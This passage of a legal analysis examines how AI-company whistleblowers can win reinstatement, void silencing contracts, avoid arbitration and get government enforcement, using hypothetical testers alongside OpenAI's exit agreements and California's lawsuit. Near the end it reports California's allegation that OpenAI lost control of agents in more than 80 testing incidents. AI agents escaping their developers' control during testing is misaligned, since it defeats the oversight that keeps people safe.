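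If Hanna shows reasonable cause, the judge "shall" issue appropriate relief. But another clause allows temporary relief that the judge considers "just and proper", and a company could argue that those words bring back the usual test. The National Labor Relations Act uses the same phrase. *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024) concerned seven Memphis workers whom Starbucks dismissed during a union drive. The US Supreme Court held that judges must apply the usual test under that act, including the requirement to show irreparable harm, because Congress had not clearly told them otherwise.

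SB 53 does seem to set a different rule. It ties the word "shall" to reasonable cause, which the labor act does not. It also requires the judge to consider the chilling effect on other employees, which back pay for Hanna does little to repair. She should win this argument, though the judge would still have much discretion over what relief is "appropriate". The judge might order the company to let her test models again, or only to keep paying her.

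A temporary order normally lasts until the court or agency decides the case, unless the judge sets an end date. Under Section 1107.1, the company can't suspend the order by appealing. Without that section, an appeal in California would normally suspend an injunction that requires someone to act, such as an order to rehire Hanna, and appeals often take more than a year.

The exception for unrelated misconduct could cause trouble for Ravi Menon. His company would say that copying test transcripts to his laptop had nothing to do with his memo. Ravi would answer that his whole claim is about whether the copying was the real reason he was dismissed. If the judge agreed with the company, the company could dismiss him again on the day he came back.

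LawAI notes that any employee who reports a breach of SB 53 can seek an injunction under the 2017 sections, even if he is not a covered employee. The Labor Commissioner can also ask a court for an injunction while investigating a complaint, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New California Law Raises the Stakes in Labor Commissioner Investigations and Whistleblower* (2017). That could help an employee who can't afford a lawyer in the first weeks after losing his job.

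### How miners get their jobs back

The federal Mine Act of 1977 gives miners a stronger right to reinstatement. Under the procedure quoted in a court opinion on Justia, a dismissed miner has 60 days to complain to the Secretary of Labor, who must start investigating within 15 days. If the Secretary finds that the complaint was "not frivolously brought" and applies for reinstatement, an independent commission must order it immediately, pending a final decision. The rules, reproduced on CustomsMobile, give the employer 10 days to request a hearing and require the judge to hold it within 10 days of the request.

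Gray, a miner who secured tunnel roofs for North Fork Coal, said the company dismissed him for complaining about hazards and refusing dangerous work. According to the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, the Secretary applied for his reinstatement on 13 August 2009, and a judge held the hearing on 2 September. The judge ordered his reinstatement. Hinshaw's *Sixth Circuit Mine Operator Not Required to Provide Temporary Reinstatement for Miner* reports that Gray and the company instead agreed that it would pay him without his working.

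The Secretary later concluded that North Fork had not broken the law. Gray could still pursue the claim himself, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2012 that the company did not have to keep him reinstated while he did so. Temporary reinstatement lasts longer when the government continues to support the miner's claim. The Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission held in 2024 that a miner who loses before a judge stays reinstated until 30 days after the commission rules, or until 40 days after the judge's ruling if the commission declines to review the case.

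Employers object that they must pay people who may turn out to have no case. In 2023 Crimson Oak Grove Resources told the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission that the procedure deprived it of due process. For AI companies, the Mine Act's timetable seems more worth copying than its low standard of proof. An AI company, like a mine, can send a reinstated worker home if he loses, but it can't take back what a researcher has learned about an unreleased model.

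### *Bechtel* and the orders that employers ignored

Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the Labor Department orders preliminary reinstatement if its investigators find reasonable cause to believe a complaint has merit. OSHA, the agency within the department that investigates these complaints, calls immediate reinstatement "the norm" in its rule for such cases (OSHA, 2015). An employer's objection does not suspend the order.

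John Bechtel, a vice president at Competitive Technologies, said the company dismissed him in June 2003 for raising concerns about its financial reporting. The Labor Department ordered his reinstatement in February 2005, but the company refused to take him back. A federal trial judge ordered it to comply. In *Bechtel v. Competitive Technologies, Inc.* (2006), two of the three judges on the Second Circuit panel set that ruling aside, for different reasons.

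The difficulty comes from the airline statute whose procedure Sarbanes-Oxley borrows. It lets courts enforce orders "issued under paragraph (3)", headed "Final order", but preliminary orders come under paragraph (2). Judge Dennis Jacobs concluded that courts have no power to enforce preliminary orders. He thought Congress could have intended this, because these orders depend on tentative findings, and enforcing them could move an employee in and out of the job as each level of review reached a different result. Judge Straub dissented, arguing that Congress could hardly have wanted to let employers ignore reinstatement orders without penalty. Judge Leval thought neither reading made complete sense of the statute. He left the question open and voted against Bechtel because the department had not told the company enough about the evidence.

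Bechtel eventually lost his retaliation claim too, when the Second Circuit rejected his challenge to its dismissal in March 2013 (Law360, *2nd Circ. Clarifies Burden Of Proof In SOX Whistleblower Suit*). That gives Jacobs's argument some force, since enforcing the order could have made the company employ him for years because of a claim that failed.

In a more recent case, Exxon Mobil disobeyed a reinstatement order for more than 600 days, according to the Third Circuit's *Gulden v. Exxon Mobil Corporation* (2024). Lindsey Gulden and Damian Burch believed that Exxon had overvalued its production from an oil basin by about $20 billion. They objected internally, and the company dismissed them in 2020. They complained to the Labor Department in February 2021, and it ordered their reinstatement in October 2022. After Exxon failed to comply, they moved their claim to a federal trial court, as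 the law allows after 180 days, and the department closed its own case. The appeals court held, by two votes to one, that the reinstatement order ended when the department's case did. The dissenting judge disagreed about that, but she also thought that courts cannot enforce preliminary orders.

The department can't fine a company for disobeying, either. Its review board ruled in 2007 that its judges have no such power.

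The federal AI bill would probably have the same problem, since it uses the airline procedure and its text has no clause on enforcing preliminary orders. Hanna might win an order that her company could ignore, then lose the order by asking for a jury. Congress could add a sentence letting courts enforce preliminary orders, which, as Jacobs pointed out, the whistleblower statute for truck drivers expressly does. A second sentence could keep the order in force when the employee moves to court.

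Gitau and colleagues propose adding injunctions to the bill, modeled on the California section that lets the Labor Commissioner petition a court. Section 1107.1 would be a better model because an employee can use it without persuading an official to act.

### Could a safety tester go back to work?

Hanna's company could easily restore her salary and desk, but to do her job she also needs access to unreleased models, computing time to run tests, and colleagues who tell her what they have noticed. If an order restored only her title, the company could give her last year's model and almost no computing time. Her lawyer should ask for the same model access as the other testers and at least as much computing time as she had before. A judge can check both against the company's records, but can't make her colleagues trust her.

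Distrust alone doesn't usually prevent reinstatement. An administrative judge ordered a small Virginia bank to reinstate its chief financial officer, David Welch, even though he would have had to work closely with people who disliked and distrusted him. The bank did not comply, and Welch later lost his case on appeal. In *Hagman v. Washington Mutual*, the employee refused to return because the manager who had threatened her still had influence over her work. The judge found her refusal reasonable and awarded her $642,941 in front pay instead.

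Security is a more serious objection. Hanna's work teaches her how to get weapons advice out of a model, and Ravi has already taken files home. A company that wrongly distrusts an employee can pay him for the time he missed, but if its distrust is justified, one more day of access could let him copy something that nobody can recover. The Labor Department's rules for airline cases still bar preliminary reinstatement if the employer proves that the employee is a security risk. OSHA removed that exception from its Sarbanes-Oxley rules, over employers' objections, and prefers to judge each case on its facts. The statute that the AI bill borrows does not contain the exception, so the department would have to decide again whether to include it for AI companies.

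Still, an employer can describe almost any AI whistleblower as a security risk, since reporting a dangerous model means telling somebody about it. A judge should ask for evidence of theft or carelessness beyond the protected report itself. Competitive Technologies called its former employees a security risk only after the department had ordered their reinstatement, and the administrative judge treated the claim as one factor to weigh. Hanna's company could also reduce the risk by giving her a monitored machine for testing models and no access to the weights.

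Paid leave is the obvious compromise while a security dispute continues. If the researchers OpenAI dismissed this autumn sued to get their jobs back, a judge might have to decide within weeks whether to restore their access, long before a trial settled whether they had mishandled information. OSHA calls such paid leave "economic reinstatement" and allows it where the evidence shows that an immediate return is inadvisable, but neither side has a right to choose it. The employee gets full pay and benefits, and the employer can't recover the money if it wins.

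For Hanna, leave would have to include continued vesting of her shares, or she would lose about half her pay. Even then, it would protect her income much better than her career or the public, because her knowledge would go out of date and she could not test the next model. Her $557,000 a year would be about 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and the company might consider that a cheap way to keep her out of the building. A judge could limit this by ordering leave for 60 days and then requiring the company to show why she still can't return.

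### Workers whose visas depend on the job

Suppose Ravi holds an H-1B, a temporary work visa that depends on an employer's sponsorship. After a dismissal, he normally has at most 60 days to find another sponsor, change his immigration status or leave the country. Gitau and colleagues point out that an employee in his position also risks uprooting his family and losing years of progress towards permanent residence. Back pay can't undo much of that, so he needs an order far sooner than Hanna does. The Labor Department took 20 months in the Exxon case, about ten times as long as he would have.

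A California injunction could arrive in time but might not be enough. Immigration officials usually treat a job as ending on the last day of paid employment, so paid leave may protect Ravi for a while, though it's unclear how long he could stay on the visa without working. A state judge could perhaps order the company to sponsor him again, but couldn't make the federal government approve the application.

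Gitau and colleagues propose that Congress treat it as retaliation when an employer withdraws or declines to renew a worker's visa petition because of a protected report. A worker who made a credible showing, with documents, that retaliation had put his immigration status at risk would get a work permit and protection from deportation for up to two years. He could renew both while his complaint under the bill was pending. Without them, he might have to leave the country before anyone decided his case.

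A worker about to lose his job for poor performance might file a complaint just to stay in the country. The requirement for documents should stop the weakest claims, and a wrongly granted work permit wouldn't harm the employer, which doesn't have to take him back. A more serious weakness is that the proposal sets no deadline for the Department of Homeland Security to decide. If the department took six months, Ravi's 60 days would run out long before he had a permit. Congress could avoid this by making a temporary permit take effect on the day a worker applies.

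## Contracts that silence employees or keep them out of court

An employee can give up many of these remedies before any dispute begins. When Hanna Weiss joined her company, she probably signed a confidentiality agreement and agreed to take future disputes to a private arbitrator. When the company dismissed her, it may have offered her severance pay if she released her legal claims and promised not to criticise it (a non-disparagement term).

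If Hanna signs a release of her claims in return for money she wasn't already owed, a court will usually enforce it. California's Civil Code exempts claims she didn't know about when she signed, but employees can waive this exemption, and severance agreements commonly include the waiver. If she signs one and a former colleague later shows her an email proving that she lost her job because of her memo, she may be unable to sue.

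Confidentiality and non-disparagement terms can stop Hanna from reporting. A court would probably refuse to enforce them against her for writing to the Attorney General, but she may not know that, and few people want to fight their employer's lawyers over it.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in *Vox* that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. She wrote that even acknowledging the agreement's existence was a breach. Anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars. Gizmodo reported that some employees had only a week to decide whether to sign.

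The blog post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* reproduces part of the non-disparagement wording. Employees promised not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to any third party, in a manner reasonably calculated to harm its reputation. Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out that this covered criticism based on publicly known facts. The company therefore can't have needed the term to protect its secrets.

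Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022, resigned and refused to sign a promise to stay quiet. AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, puts the equity he risked at about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth. An ordinary retaliation claim would have fitted his case badly, because OpenAI had threatened equity he had already earned over his refusal to sign, rather than dismissing him for a report. If it had cancelled the equity, he would probably have had to sue for breach of contract and argue about what the equity documents allowed.

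Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised within days. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his post, in which he wrote that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he "did not know this was happening". *Vox* then obtained company documents containing the clawback provisions. According to Gizmodo, some reportedly bore the signatures of Altman and the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. Altman's signature made his account harder to accept, though it doesn't prove that he had read or remembered the provision.

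On 23 May OpenAI told former employees in a memo that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed (NBC Los Angeles, 2024). OpenAI also promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from existing ones. The release did not cover mutual clauses, so anyone who had negotiated a promise from the company not to criticise them could still be bound.

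When Anthropic faced similar questions about its own agreements, its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had never tied non-disparagement terms to vested equity. He did not deny that it had offered some employees confidential non-disparagement agreements, but said that anyone who had signed one was now free to say so, and that Anthropic, too, would continue to honour mutual agreements.

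### The "Right to Warn" letter and the SEC complaint

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring the problem. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee who gave his name.

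The letter asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- no agreement forbidding criticism over risks, and no retaliation through vested equity;
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- freedom to raise concerns publicly, as long as trade secrets stay protected;
- no retaliation against those who share confidential information about risks with the public after other processes have failed.

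The third and fourth principles depend on a distinction between trade secrets and other confidential information. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, one of the signatories, defines trade secrets as information that would help somebody replicate a system and cost the company its competitive advantage. Confidential information is a larger category that includes internal discussions and safety systems that give no such advantage. For example, an employee could reveal that a company had skipped a test without helping any rival build a model.

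In July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate OpenAI's agreements. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024), their lawyer alleged that the agreements prohibited employees from telling the SEC about securities violations and made them give up any whistleblower award. OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

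On 1 August, Senator Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, how many employees had requested permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it. A company that requires employees to ask permission finds out who is about to report it. The SEC rarely confirms or denies an investigation, so it isn't clear how far it pursued the complaint.

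### What company policies say now

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024 and has since expanded it. Under the version that OpenAI (2026) adopted on 12 January, staff are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority" and need not tell the company first. The policy counts Congress as an outside authority, which SB 53 may not do. It covers contractors as well as employees and mentions the California Attorney General's hotline for reporting potentially catastrophic safety issues. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called it the most comprehensive policy at any frontier AI company.

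The policy falls short of what the letter asked for. Anonymous reports go to OpenAI's compliance team, which can escalate them to a board committee, but the policy provides no independent organisation to receive them. It lists media leaks as misconduct, and only its appendix for the European Union acknowledges a limited right to go public. In the accompanying announcement, OpenAI said that current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets, except in protected disclosures, and gave national security as a reason. A company can also rewrite its policy, and an employee who relied on it might have to persuade a court that it was a binding promise.

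Other developers had published less. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that Anthropic's public document covers suspected breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and leaves other misconduct to policies the company had not released. As of December 2025, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral had published nothing or only fragments of their policies.

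The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored the companies a month earlier, before these changes at Anthropic and OpenAI. Google averaged 4.9, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0, with individual items scored up to 10.

### Making a term unenforceable or forbidding it

Suppose Ravi Menon's contract forbids him to discuss test results with anyone outside the company, with no exceptions. A law can stop the company from enforcing this clause against him after he has reported a danger, or it can forbid the company to write the clause at all. The first kind helps Ravi only if he reports despite the clause. It also gives the company little reason to remove the clause, because most employees who read it will obey. Under the second kind, the company breaks the law by writing the clause, even if no employee has considered reporting.

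SEC Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, is the best-known law of the second kind. It bars anyone from taking "any action to impede an individual" from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. The ban covers "enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement" over such communications, with an exception for some information covered by lawyer-client confidentiality.

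The SEC first enforced the rule against a contract term in 2015. The engineering company KBR had warned witnesses in internal investigations that it might discipline them if they discussed the matter without its legal department's approval. KBR paid $130,000 to settle, although the SEC knew of no employee whom the warning had silenced.

Penalties have since grown. The investment firm D. E. Shaw paid $10 million in 2023. In January 2024, J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million, apparently the largest penalty for breaking this rule alone. Its settlement agreements had let clients answer the SEC's questions but barred them from contacting the SEC on their own.

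In September 2024 seven listed companies paid a total of more than $3 million because their agreements required employees to give up whistleblower awards. The complaint against OpenAI alleged the same of its agreements. In January 2025 the SEC charged the hedge fund manager Two Sigma under the rule for requiring departing employees to state that they had filed no complaint with any government agency, though most of the firm's $90 million penalty related to failings in its investment models.

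The rule also applies to private companies, so being unlisted would not have exempted OpenAI. Monolith Resources, a private energy technology company, paid $225,000 under it in 2023. But only the SEC can enforce the rule, and it protects only communications with the SEC about securities law, so it would not protect Hanna's letter about a biological weapon.

SB 53 also forbids silencing terms themselves, but only for a small group of employees. Under *California § 1107.1* (Counsel Stack, 2025), a frontier developer may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making the disclosures the act protects. It also may not enter into a contract that prevents the employee from making a disclosure protected by section 1102.5. This second ban fills a gap, because section 1102.5 forbids employers to adopt silencing rules and policies but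 doesn't mention contracts.

The developer must also tell covered employees about their rights, for example by posting a notice in the workplace or sending a written one every year. This may do more good than the ban, because an employee who has just read that she may write to the Attorney General is less likely to believe a contract that forbids it.

SB 53's ban, in section 1107.1, sets no fine for including an illegal term. An employee could ask a court to order the term's removal, but few people will sue over a clause while they still work for the company. The section also doesn't expressly mention former employees, so a developer that sends exit papers a week after someone leaves might argue that the person is no longer covered.

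The ban would have made OpenAI's 2024 agreement illegal for many of its safety researchers, insofar as it stopped them from reporting to the authorities. OpenAI could have fixed this by adding a sentence that exempted protected disclosures, and Kokotajlo would still have had to promise never to criticise the company in public.

Another California law, the Silenced No More Act, goes further in one respect by barring employers, since 2022, from using separation agreements to stop people disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, even to a newspaper. It also gives them at least five business days to consult a lawyer, and a one-week deadline only just meets this minimum. But the Act does not protect an employee who discloses a danger that breaks no law.

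The AI Whistleblower Protection Act provides that no contract, policy or condition of employment may waive or alter the rights it grants. Gitau and colleagues accept that this would stop a company from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against someone who had made a protected disclosure. They argue that it would not help the larger group of employees who stay silent because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that a contract binds them.

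They propose a ban modelled on Rule 21F-17, covering any agreement that employees "could reasonably be understood" to face as a restriction on reporting.

The test would be how a reasonable reader understands the clause, so a company could not avoid the ban by using vague wording. Congress would also have to decide who enforces the ban. The bill lets people complain only about violations of its subsection (a), and the fine that Gitau and colleagues propose is also limited to that subsection. If Congress put the ban anywhere else, it would need to extend both the right to complain and the fine to cover it.

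### Arbitration

A pre-dispute arbitration agreement would send Hanna's claims to a private arbitrator instead of a court. In principle, she would keep the same rights, and the arbitrator could award whatever a court could. But she would have no jury, and usually less power to demand the internal messages that might prove why the company dismissed her. If the arbitrator misread SB 53, a court normally couldn't correct the mistake.

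Alexander Colvin, a scholar of labour relations, found that employees won about 21% of the employment arbitrations from 2003 to 2007 that an arbitrator decided, a lower rate than other researchers had found for trials. The comparison is imperfect because different kinds of cases go to arbitration and to trial. Arbitration also has advantages for employees. It is usually faster, California makes the employer pay the arbitrator, and some employees may prefer that their next employer can't find their complaint online.

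The public loses more than the employee does when a claim goes to arbitration. Anyone can read Devin Kim's allegations against xAI because he filed them in court. California requires arbitration providers to publish the employer's name and the outcome of each case, but not what the employee had warned about. Arbitrators' decisions also set no precedent, so if most claims under SB 53 go to arbitration, it may be years before anyone knows who counts as a covered employee or whether the act allows damages.

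California can do little about mandatory arbitration because the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 makes arbitration agreements as binding as other contracts and overrides state laws that single them out. California's courts can still apply general rules against unfair contracts. In *Armendariz v. Foundation Health* (2000), the state's Supreme Court required employment arbitration to have a neutral arbitrator, adequate access to evidence, a written decision and all the remedies a court could grant.

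In 2019 the Legislature tried to go further by forbidding employers to make arbitration of Labor Code claims a condition of employment. Agreements that employees had already signed remained enforceable. Like Rule 21F-17, the law penalised the employer for demanding the term. The Ninth Circuit struck it down in 2023, by two votes to one, because it discouraged arbitration agreements, which federal law protects. SB 53's ban on silencing contracts therefore won't keep Hanna out of arbitration.

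An employee bound by an arbitration agreement could still turn to a court or the Labor Commissioner. A California court can grant a temporary order while the arbitration is pending if the eventual award might be ineffective without it. That condition could bring back some of the argument about irreparable harm that section 1107.1 avoids. The Labor Commissioner can also investigate and sue, because the Commissioner never signed the agreement.

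Congress, unlike California, can make exceptions to the Federal Arbitration Act. It made one in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which invalidates any pre-dispute arbitration agreement that requires arbitration of a Sarbanes-Oxley retaliation claim. Congress put no such provision in Dodd-Frank's own section on retaliation. Two federal appeals courts, in *Khazin v. TD Ameritrade* (2014) and *Daly v. Citigroup* (2019), inferred from this omission that companies can send Dodd-Frank retaliation claims to arbitration.

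Trevor Murray first sued UBS under Dodd-Frank, and in 2014 a judge sent that claim to arbitration. He then brought the Sarbanes-Oxley claim that went to a jury. An employee of a listed AI company who has signed an arbitration agreement may face the same choice between seeking double back pay from an arbitrator and seeking single back pay from a jury.

The federal AI bill would probably let employees avoid arbitration. The rights it grants could not be waived by an agreement requiring arbitration "prior to seeking relief", and Sayidali and colleagues read the bill as barring the clauses that companies use "to keep disputes out of view". A company might argue that the bill bars only clauses that require arbitration before going to court, not clauses that replace court with arbitration. That argument seems weak, because the bill would then forbid the milder clause and allow the more drastic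 one. Congress could remove the doubt by copying the sentence from Sarbanes-Oxley.

| Law | Terms that silence employees | Pre-dispute arbitration agreements |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (section 1107.1) | Forbidden, if they block a covered employee's protected disclosures | Usually enforceable |
| Section 1102.5 | Rules and policies forbidden; contracts forbidden for covered employees, through SB 53 | Usually enforceable |
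| Sarbanes-Oxley | Cannot waive the employee's rights | Unenforceable |
| Dodd-Frank | Forbidden by Rule 21F-17, if they impede communication with the SEC | Enforceable, according to two appeals courts |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Cannot waive the employee's rights, but not forbidden | Probably unenforceable |

### Documents, trade secrets and model weights

A company that faces a retaliation claim may bring a counterclaim against the employee. Ravi's company could sue him for breaking his confidentiality agreement and taking trade secrets because he copied test transcripts to his laptop. Even a weak counterclaim would add to his legal bills and might push him to settle.

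The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives an employee immunity under federal and state trade secret laws if she discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She may also use the secret in a retaliation lawsuit if she files any document containing it under seal. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements. An employer that doesn't can still sue an employee under the act, but cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from her.

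The immunity fits AI risks imperfectly because it covers reports of violations but not of dangers. If Hanna tells the Attorney General only that the model is dangerous, the company could argue that she has no immunity for the technical details in her letter. If she also says that releasing it would break the company's published safety framework, she is reporting a suspected violation of SB 53 and her position is much stronger. The immunity also doesn't cover reporting to a newspaper or accessing files without permission. Because the immunity applies to trade secret law, a company may try suing for breach of contract instead.

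Section 1107.1 does not repeat section 1102.5's exception for trade secrets, so a covered employee whose warning necessarily includes a trade secret should rely on section 1107.1 first.

An employee who takes documents runs a greater legal risk than one who only describes them. Timothy Loftus, a director at the insurer Unum, took company documents and gave them to his lawyer. In 2016 a federal judge refused to dismiss Unum's trade secret claim at the outset, because Loftus had not yet proved that he took the documents only to report a violation. An employee may therefore have to spend heavily on a lawsuit before the immunity for reporting violations protects them.

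Courts also look at how much the employee took. Mary Cafasso copied nearly eleven gigabytes of files from a General Dynamics subsidiary before suing it for fraud on the government. In 2011 the Ninth Circuit held her liable for breaking her confidentiality agreement. It said that even if whistleblowers deserved an exception, they would have to show that they reasonably needed the documents they removed. But in 2017 a federal judge let Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at the Californian bank BofI, argue that public policy justified his copying of files, and a jury later awarded him $1.5 million. Under this approach, Ravi should be able to justify taking transcripts of the nerve agent tests, but not a whole folder of unrelated ones.

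Companies have good reasons to be strict about confidentiality. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. The weights of an advanced model are even more important to protect than commercial secrets, because whoever copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot get them back. Even a well-meaning employee who kept a copy on a badly protected laptop could lose it to a thief.

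This is a strong argument for limiting what whistleblowers can take, but it gives little reason to stop them from speaking to the authorities. Hanna can explain what the model did, when she tested it and who read her memo without copying any weights, and she can leave out the instructions for the weapon. If the Attorney General needs the full transcripts, the office can demand them from the company and arrange to receive them securely. OpenAI's policy leaves room for something like this, because it treats taking documents outside the company's systems as theft "unless protected by law". An employee who copies a file therefore has to judge in advance whether a court would find the copying protected.

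## Fines, prosecutions and government enforcement

An official with a subpoena can demand documents that an employee would take a legal risk by copying. Government enforcement also costs the whistleblower nothing, and the penalty need not depend on her salary, so a regulator could fine Hanna Weiss's company even if Weiss had lost little pay. In 2016 the SEC fined International Game Technology, a slot machine maker, $500,000 for firing an employee who had reported that the company's accounts might be distorted. The SEC brought no other charge against the company.

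Hanna would not control such a case, though. Officials might decide it wasn't worth their time, or settle it for less than she wanted. Her name might also come out. Federal officials acknowledge that serving as a witness may reveal who made the original report, according to GAO's *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a study by Congress's auditors.

### Does SB 53's $1 million penalty cover retaliation?

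California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer that breaks certain rules in SB 53. Lawyers disagree about whether this penalty covers retaliation. *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, a note for employers by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, lists it among the consequences of breaking the act's whistleblower rules. LawAI contrasts the $1 million with the "meagre" $10,000 for retaliation.

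The statute supports LawAI on the $1 million. The penalty clause, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, applies to a large developer that does any of the following:

- fails to publish or send a document that the chapter requires;
- makes a false or misleading statement of the kind the chapter forbids;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- fails to follow its own safety framework.

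Retaliation isn't on the list, and the ban on it is in a different code. The official digest at the front of the California Legislature's text also describes the Attorney General's penalty alongside the transparency rules, and the enforcement of the whistleblower protections separately, two paragraphs later.

The $10,000 penalty doesn't cover every case. Section 1102.5, as published by FindLaw, sets it for "each violation of this section", and section 1107.1 has no such penalty of its own. A company that dismisses an employee for reporting that it skipped a promised test violates section 1102.5 and owes the employee up to $10,000. If the employee instead reported a danger that breaks no law, the dismissal violates only section 1107.1. The Private Attorneys General Act, which lets California employees sue for penalties on the state's behalf, sets a default penalty for Labor Code violations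 that lack one. It is usually $100 per employee per pay period, a negligible amount for a frontier developer.

The Attorney General might still be able to seek the $1 million penalty indirectly. A large developer's framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries it out. If Hanna's company had written there that staff could report failed tests without fear of retaliation, dismissing her would arguably be a failure to comply with its own framework, which is one of the listed violations. A company could avoid this risk by leaving the promise out.

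In Ravi's case, the state can more simply seek up to $1 million for the skipped test itself, regardless of how the company treated him. That penalty gives the company a reason to run its tests, but perhaps also to get rid of anyone likely to report skipped ones.

### What the Labor Commissioner can do

An employee who can't afford a lawyer can complain to California's Labor Commissioner, whose staff investigate for free. If they find retaliation, the Commissioner can order the employer to rehire the employee and pay lost wages, interest and penalties. If the employer ignores the order, the Commissioner is likely to take it to court.

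The Commissioner may not accept a complaint under SB 53 alone. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination* lists more than 60 laws that the Commissioner enforces. The June 2026 version includes sections 1102.5 and 98.6 but not section 1107.1. This may be an oversight, since section 1107.1 refers to administrative proceedings and citations, which suggests that the Legislature expected an agency to handle some cases. If Hanna can point to any suspected violation, it would be safer to complain under section 1102.5 as well, within the year that the list allows for most claims.

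Section 98.6 carries a separate penalty of up to $10,000, also payable to the employee. Ravi could ask for both penalties, though an official might refuse to penalise one dismissal twice.

The same list covers employees who take time off to donate bone marrow and employees who refuse to use a livestock pass during a flood. An investigator with that range of work is unlikely to know much about testing models for biological risks. She has to decide only whether Hanna had reasonable cause to think the model was dangerous and why the company dismissed her, not whether the model was in fact dangerous. The Commissioner's staff routinely investigate why employees were dismissed, but they may need an outside expert to help judge whether Hanna's belief was reasonable.

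### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July break-in at Hugging Face, but apparently not over retaliation. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed by the California Attorney General's Office, cites only the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. In the introduction, the state accuses OpenAI of putting growth ahead of safety but doesn't mention any punished employee. The press accounts don't describe a retaliation claim either, so the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn would have to bring their own cases.

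The suit does show what the state can find out for itself. California Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, after publicly disclosing 27.

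The state also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If so, an employee who knows which documents exist would be very useful to investigators, who could then ask for those documents by name.

OpenAI disputes the state's account. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes a spokesman who said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

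LawAI warned in January that the Attorney General had no clear mandate to act on a reported danger unless somebody had broken the law. Bonta now argues that unsafe testing is itself a public nuisance, which a court can order a company to end. If he wins, his office will have a clearer reason to act on a letter like Hanna's.

The unfair competition law could in principle reach retaliation too. It forbids any "unlawful" business practice, and California officials have used it against breaches of the Labor Code. But the penalty is at most $2,500 per violation, and a company that dismisses one tester has committed one violation, or perhaps a handful. Penalties can add up when a company misleads the public. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, where the state had proved hundreds of thousands of violations.

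### OSHA's record

Of the four federal agencies that GAO compared, only OSHA reported both investigating retaliation and providing relief for it. The SEC investigates retaliation but reported providing no relief to the employee. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reported doing neither. An employee whose company lied to consumers about a chatbot's safety might well go to the FTC, but it has no statutory power to protect her from retaliation. In California she would have to rely on section 1102.5.

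OSHA enforces the anti-retaliation rules in 25 federal statutes, and it would probably be the first agency to receive a complaint under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Its investigators check that a complaint meets the basic legal requirements, ask the employer for its side and let the employee reply. They may then interview witnesses and read documents. They also try to settle some cases by mediation.

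OSHA has more whistleblower complaints to handle than before and fewer staff to handle them. It took on 3,352 complaints in 2025, up from an average of 3,027 a year from 2018 to 2023, according to *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, a note by the law firm Conn Maciel Carey. Its whistleblower staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025. That is about 29 new complaints per employee in 2025, compared with about 21 for the 2023 staff at the earlier average.

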